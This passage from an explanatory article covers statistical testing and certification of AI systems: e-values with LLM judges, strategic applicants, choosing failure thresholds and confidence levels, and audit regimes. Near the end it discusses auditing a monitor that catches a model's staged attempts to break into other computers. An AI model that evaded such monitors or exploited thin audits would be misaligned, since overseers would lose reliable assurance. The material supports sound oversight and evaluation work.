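*Prediction-Powered E-Values* (Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert, 2025) combines e-values with PPI. The judge labels every output, and people label a random share. The judge's label determines the multiplier. When a person also labels the output, the tester adds a correction, which is the human-based multiplier minus the judge-based one, divided by the probability of human labelling. On average, the corrected multiplier equals the human-based one, so a bad judge makes the score grow more slowly but doesn't raise the false certification rate. The tester can also improve the judge during the test, as long as they use only past data.

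The multiplier must never be negative, so the tester has to keep the multipliers closer to 1 if people label few outputs. If people label 10%, the tester could use multipliers of 1.008 for a good output and 0.928 for a failure. With the running example's judge, testing the chatbot would take about 1,000 judge labels and 100 human labels on average, instead of 180 human labels without a judge. Even with a perfect judge, this kind of test would need at least about 60 human labels.

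Other methods also choose which outputs to label. *CELEUS* (2026) describes one that draws from a fixed pool, favours outputs where its predictions seem least reliable, and corrects for the uneven sampling. It reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer labelled outputs than the methods it was compared with. To extend the result from the pool to the whole distribution, it adds a margin that, for a given chance of error, depends only on the size of the pool. If the tester allows a 1% chance of error for this step, the margin is 0.5 percentage points for a pool of 100,000 outputs and 5.1 points for a pool of 1,000. The 5.1-point margin is larger than the gap between the chatbot and its threshold.

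Zhou and colleagues let an auditor choose where to look next based on what has already failed. Their e-processes test both the hypothesis that the system has no seriously weak area and the hypothesis that the auditor's search strategy will eventually find one. Rejecting the second hypothesis means the system has passed this particular audit, but it shows that the system is reliable everywhere only if the auditor would eventually have found any weak area that existed.

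### Who decides to apply

So far π has been fixed, but it depends on which developers choose to apply, and the test affects that choice. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a company that can pay $10 million for a drug trial. An ineffective drug has a 5% chance of approval, and an effective one 80%.

If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective loses $5 million on average by applying, so it doesn't apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. If companies then applied with 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would be ineffective. Reducing an ineffective drug's chance of approval from 5% to 0.5% would make applying unprofitable again.

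In general, a test deters developers who know their systems are unsafe if

α × payoff ≤ cost of applying

At α = 5%, the test deters such developers only if a certificate is worth no more than 20 times the cost of the test. If human labels cost $10 each, the chatbot's test costs $2,000, so the certificate could be worth at most $40,000. Cheap judges make the problem worse because they lower the cost of each attempt. A certifier could charge a fee for every attempt, high enough that each one would lose money on average, which would deter retries as well.

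Bates and colleagues also apply the condition to the US drug regulator, the FDA, assuming trials cost $50 million. Requiring two successful trials makes it unprofitable to submit a placebo that would bring in $10 billion of profit if approved. Under a looser procedure with a chance of approval near 5%, submitting the same placebo would earn a company $444 million on average. They acknowledge that these calculations leave out lawsuits and damage to reputation, and that companies seldom know for certain that a drug is ineffective.

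Shi, Bates and Wainwright (2024), in *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents*, allow for that uncertainty. A company that cares only about average profit won't apply unless it thinks its chance of passing is at least cost/payoff. If companies judge their chances correctly, then by the same reasoning as for the pass rate, at most α × payoff/cost of certificates are false. Shi and colleagues prove a slightly tighter limit, which is 47% at α = 5% and 9% at α = 1% when the payoff is ten times the cost.

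A stricter α also discourages good applicants. *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025) therefore counts it as an error when the developer of a good product never applies, just as when a good product fails the test. It also shows that applicants with bad products choose the smallest sample the rules permit. A chatbot that fails 12% of the time has a 2.5% chance of passing the 29-output test, about seven times its chance with 200 labels. A certifier who lets developers choose the sample size should set a high minimum.

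Bates and colleagues suggest replacing the all-or-nothing certificate with a cap on the applicant's earnings, equal to the cost of the test times an e-value. An applicant with a bad product then can't profit on average, and the regulator doesn't need to know what the market is worth. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas, 2026) extends this to applicants who can stop testing whenever they like. When the regulator pays rewards at the end, the contract deters all bad applicants if and only if the reward divided by the cost is an e-process.

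Rewards paid along the way have to be smaller, because the regulator can't take them back if later evidence is worse. If a test costs $50,000, for example, the regulator could let the developer earn $500,000 when the score first reaches 20 and another $2.5 million when it reaches 100. A bad system has at most a 5% chance of reaching the first score and a 1% chance of reaching the second, so its expected reward is at most $50,000, the cost of the test.

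Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask when a regulator can deter every unsafe provider and still attract every safe one. In their model, this is possible only if any random mixture of unsafe systems is also unsafe. A single limit on the failure rate meets that condition, but a checklist of separate limits usually doesn't. Suppose the limits are 10% for insults and 10% for bad medical advice. One system has failure rates of 15% and 1%, and another has 1% and 15%. Each exceeds one limit, but a service that sends each request to one of them at random, with equal probability, has rates of 8% and 8%, which meet both limits. The regulator can prevent this by treating such mixtures as unsafe, but will then turn away some providers that meet every limit.

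## How the threshold and the significance level are chosen

Every calculation for the chatbot uses a threshold of 10% and a significance level of 5%. People have to choose both numbers, because they can't be derived from statistics alone. The threshold, τ, is the highest failure rate people will tolerate from a system in use, so it determines which systems deserve a certificate. The significance level, α, is the risk they will accept of being wrong about whether a system meets that threshold. Changing α changes how often the test makes each kind of mistake.

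### Different promises from similar evidence

A developer might claim that a system fails "less than 1% of the time, at 95% confidence" or "less than 2% of the time, at 99.9% confidence", where 95% confidence means that α is 5%. If no output fails, the first claim requires 299 outputs and the second 342, so they need nearly the same amount of evidence. In a service that answers a million questions a day, the first claim allows almost 10,000 failures a day and the second almost 20,000. But if 1,000 systems failed at exactly each test's threshold rate, the first test would certify about 50 of them and the second about one.

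The chatbot's 10 failures in 200 outputs also support several claims. Its failure rate is below 8.3% at 95% confidence, below 9.8% at 99% and below 11.6% at 99.9%. A developer who chose τ and α after seeing the result could quote whichever pair sounded best, so the tester has to fix both beforehand.

Tightening α takes far fewer extra outputs than tightening τ by the same factor. The length of a clean run grows in proportion to 1/τ but only with the logarithm of 1/α. Making α fifty times stricter, from 5% to 0.1%, takes 2.3 times as many outputs, while making a low threshold fifty times stricter takes about fifty times as many.

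### Setting α by the cost of each error

One way to choose α is to weigh the harm of a false certificate against the loss from refusing a good system. Economists have analyzed this tradeoff in detail for drug approval, where a type-I error means approving a drug that doesn't work. US trials usually aim for a 2.5% chance of that error and at least 80% power. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, call these levels arbitrary and trace them to manufacturing, where rejecting a good product does far less harm than withholding an effective drug from dying patients.

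In their model, a drug either works or has only side effects, and the two are equally likely. They measure harm per patient on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). Approving a useless drug counts as a harm of 0.07, the average harm from the side effects of medical treatment. Rejecting an effective drug counts as a harm equal to the severity of the disease it would have treated. They add the harm that patients suffer during the trial, including from the delay in releasing a good drug, and find the sample size and cut-off that minimize the expected total harm.

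| Disease | Severity | Best significance level | Patients in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% | 1,633 |
| HIV/AIDS | 0.10 | 2.8% | 2,087 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

In the journal version, which has the same title, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) give ranges of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer. The 2015 paper also calculates what kind of disease would make a conventional trial, with a 2.5% significance level and 90% power, the best choice. Such a disease would have about 17,500 patients and a severity of 0.02, which is milder than any of the 25 diseases in the study.

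The same reasoning gives a cut-off for the chatbot's test. Suppose that every applicant fails either 10% of the time, and is unsafe, or 5% of the time, and is safe. Let π be the share that are unsafe, C₁ the cost of a false certificate and C₂ the cost of refusing a safe system. The tester minimises the expected cost by certifying a system with k failures in 200 whenever

(0.95/0.90)²⁰⁰⁻ᵏ × (0.05/0.10)ᵏ > π/(1 − π) × C₁/C₂

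The left side is how many times more likely a safe system is than an unsafe one to produce exactly k failures. If half the applicants are unsafe, the rule gives these tests:

| Cost of a false certificate, relative to refusing a safe system | Failures allowed in 200 | Probability of false certification | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 17 | 28% | 99% |
| Equal | 14 | 9% | 92% |
| 10 times | 11 | 1.7% | 70% |
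| 100 times | 8 | 0.14% | 33% |
| 1,000 times | 5 | 0.004% | 6% |

The standard test, which allows 12 failures, suits a tester who thinks a false certificate is between three and six times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If 90% of applicants are unsafe, the same cut-off suits only a tester who thinks refusing a safe system is worse than certifying an unsafe one. Few certifiers would defend that view, but those who use a 5% significance level out of habit may be acting on it.

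When a false certificate would do great harm, lowering α alone makes the test very hard to pass. A larger sample helps more. With 500 labels and a cost ratio of 100, the tester can allow 30 failures, which keeps the false certification rate at 0.1% and raises the power from 33% to 87%. Montazerhodjat and Lo also use larger samples when the stakes are higher, and their best tests have at least 98% power for 24 of the 25 diseases.

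The best choice also depends on the number of people affected. Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease and one form of viral pneumonia have almost the same severity in the paper's data, but the first has 32 million patients and the second about 15,000. The best trial for the first enrols 2,343 patients in each half and has a significance level of 1.5%, compared with 1,491 and 4.5% for the second. By the same logic, a chatbot with millions of users should face a longer test than one that a single office uses.

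The method's weakness is that its result depends heavily on its inputs. If nine out of ten candidate drugs were useless, instead of half, the model's best significance level for pancreatic cancer would drop from 28% to about 4%. Another input, the harm assigned to each kind of error, depends on whose losses count. Montazerhodjat and Lo point out that a dying patient may fear an experimental drug's side effects much less than the company that would face the lawsuits does. With AI the positions are often reversed, because the developer loses revenue when a tester refuses a certificate, while users bear most of the harm when a tester wrongly grants one.

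Drug regulators still use a fixed error rate. In January 2026, the FDA issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine trial data with prior probabilities. The first approach to trial design in the draft is calibration to the type-I error rate. The statistics blog post *fda guidance on bayesian clinical trials* (2026) notes this with some disappointment.

### Fixing the threshold in public

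In *Bounding the Black Box*, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl want a public authority to set the threshold before anyone tests the system. They argue that engineers can't derive an acceptable failure rate from the system itself. They compare the threshold to a speed limit, because a society that sets one accepts the accidents that still happen below it. Their main precedent is aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours.

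Their framework has two stages. First, the authority publishes the highest acceptable failure probability (δ in their notation, τ here) and the range of inputs it covers. Then the developer tests the system with two statistical tools, without needing access to its internal workings:

1. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of an input and records how confident the system is in its best wrong answer for each. It fits a normal curve to those scores to estimate how often an alteration would cause an error.
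2. gRoMA averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin for sampling error.

The system gets its certificate only if the resulting upper bound is no higher than the threshold. Anyone can repeat the test against the same published numbers, and the developer must repeat it after any major update.

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any average of independent values between 0 and 1:

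margin = √(ln(1/α) / 2n)

Solving for n gives the sample size in advance. Levy and Perl count this as an advantage because everyone can see how much evidence the certificate will require, but they also admit that the inequality is very conservative. With the chatbot's 200 labels and α = 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, so the test would allow only 2 failures instead of 12, and the chatbot would pass about once in 400 tests.

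The rule is impractical for rare failures because it requires too many inputs. Levy and Perl consider an automatic emergency brake held to aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. To get the margin down to 10⁻⁹, a tester would need about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ inputs. The exact clean-run formula gives 4.6 billion, which is still far too many for most purposes. Aviation's limit is also per hour, while the test measures errors per altered image. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second takes 108,000 an hour, so if every misread picture counted as a failure, the limit per picture would be about 10⁻¹⁴.

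Aviation doesn't show that it meets its limit by counting failures either. Doing so at 95% confidence would take about three billion flight hours without a failure. Instead, the industry's software standard, DO-178, requires developers to document and trace every step of their work. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for publishing a threshold, but not for proving by sampling that a system meets it.

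The first stage is the more useful one for chatbots. RoMA's guarantee depends on a normal distribution, and Levy and Perl report that language models often don't fit one when the altered inputs contain typing errors. An authority could publish τ and the distribution of inputs, then let testers use an exact binomial test. It should also publish α, because the public bears the risk of a wrong certificate as well as the failures. Levy and Perl say that the law must allow for that risk, but they call for public deliberation about the failure rate and not about the confidence level.

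Some developers avoid naming an acceptable rate by comparing the system with whatever it would replace. If human support staff gave bad answers 10% of the time, a 10% threshold would leave customers no worse off. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe this argument but note that many existing systems never had formal certification. They also explain that absolute thresholds are hard to set because people usually debate AI harms before they happen and have to guess how severe they will be. A comparison also needs data on the existing system. If 20 out of 200 staff answers were bad, the staff's true rate could be anywhere from about 6% to 15%, and the threshold would be just as uncertain.

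### One rate for many kinds of harm

A single failure rate gives a rude reply and a dangerous medical answer the same weight. It can also hide a category in which the system does very badly. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's questions are medical, and it gives bad answers to 60% of those but to only 3.9% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is still 5%, so it passes as often as before.

*Bounding the Black Box* proposes a risk budget, which divides the permitted failure rate among conditions. For the emergency brake, these are glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. Each condition's failure rate is weighted by how often that condition occurs, and the weighted sum must stay below the overall limit. The developer must therefore test each condition, but the budget still allows a high failure rate in a rare one. The medical questions above, for example, use only 1.2 percentage points of a 10-point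 budget.

The tester could weight failures by severity instead. If one dangerous dose counts as much as 1,000 rude replies, giving dangerous doses in 0.01% of answers counts the same as being rude in 10% of them. The verdict then depends on failures that the test will probably miss, because a sample of 200 outputs has a 2% chance of containing a dangerous dose.

Separate limits for each category are easier to enforce. If a certificate requires a pass in every category, the chance of false certification stays at or below α without adjusting the significance level, because a system that is unsafe in one category has at most an α chance of passing that category's test. But requiring every pass reduces power. If the chatbot has an 80% chance of passing in each of five categories, and the results are independent, it passes all five only 33% of the time. To raise that to 80%, the tester would need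 about 300 labels in each category, or 1,500 in total.

### Laws and measurement standards

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring and law enforcement, to pass a conformity assessment before they go on sale. As adopted in 2024, its Article 9 requires testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" suited to the system's purpose. The threshold must therefore be set before testing, but the Act doesn't give a number. Levy and Perl find that the American and Chinese rules they reviewed don't give one either, and say that neither Article 9 nor Article 15, which covers accuracy and robustness, specifies what form the evidence must take. They also cite a legal scholar's criticism that providers largely certify themselves. A developer who both sets the threshold and runs the test has an incentive to choose a threshold that the system will pass.

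US guidance focuses on measurement. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has warned that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured". *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a CAISI draft open for comment until 31 March 2026, sets out practices for testing language models and describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge.

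In a February 2026 companion report on uncertainty, NIST researchers tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks and analysed the scores with a statistical model that estimates how hard each question is. They distinguish a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider class of questions that the benchmark represents. A certificate is normally about the wider class, so it needs the larger margin of error that results from treating the questions as a sample. The NIST method can make that margin more accurate, but someone still has to choose the threshold.

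Automated graders are now part of official practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) is about evaluations graded automatically, "often by an LLM", and lists scale and consistency among their advantages. But a consistent judge can make the same mistakes on every system, and those mistakes still shift the threshold.

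### What system cards report

OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in every 100,000 GPT-5.6 turns would be flagged for harassment. A reader would need a threshold, an upper limit on the estimate and the grader's error rates to turn that forecast into a verdict.

At such a low rate, the grader's error rates matter a great deal. A grader that wrongly flagged just 0.01% of good turns would produce 10 flags in 100,000, more than the 8.6 forecast. If the forecast is right, the grader's false-alarm rate must be below 0.0086%, and the true violation rate could be anything from zero to 8.6 in 100,000 divided by the detection rate. That upper limit is 9.6 in 100,000 if the grader catches 90% of violations and 17.2 if it catches half.

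A large change can be "not statistically significant", the phrase the GPT-6 Astra card uses for a decline in its image tests. With 200 prompts for each model, for example, the usual two-sided test would miss a rise in the failure rate from 5% to 10% about half the time.

### Outside auditors under the White House accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, and the six companies promised to bring in outside auditors. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements,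 though Trump called it morally binding.

Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timeline for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have held a meeting of the board committee. None of these commitments includes a failure rate or a confidence level, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

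Without such numbers, "the controls work" can mean very different things. Suppose the control is a monitor that should catch a model's attempts to break into other computers, and two auditors each truthfully report that it caught every attempt they staged. If the first auditor staged 29 attempts, the result shows at 95% confidence that the monitor detects at least 90% of attempts like those. If the second staged only five, the result shows, at the same confidence, that it detects at least 55%.

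Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who may audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could agree to a narrow scope, or review controls that its own firm helped design, and customers might take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would gain from stricter entry rules, but the objection is sound. The developer who pays for the audit can influence the threshold, the confidence level and the range of inputs unless someone else sets them first.

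Desai favours reports that state their scope, methods and limits, and points to a new certification scheme for AI agents that repeats its technical tests every quarter. Retesting also affects the choice of α, because it reduces the harm a false certificate can do. At α = 5%, a system exactly on the threshold that passed by luck would have at most a 5% chance of passing the next test, so it would probably lose its certificate within three months.
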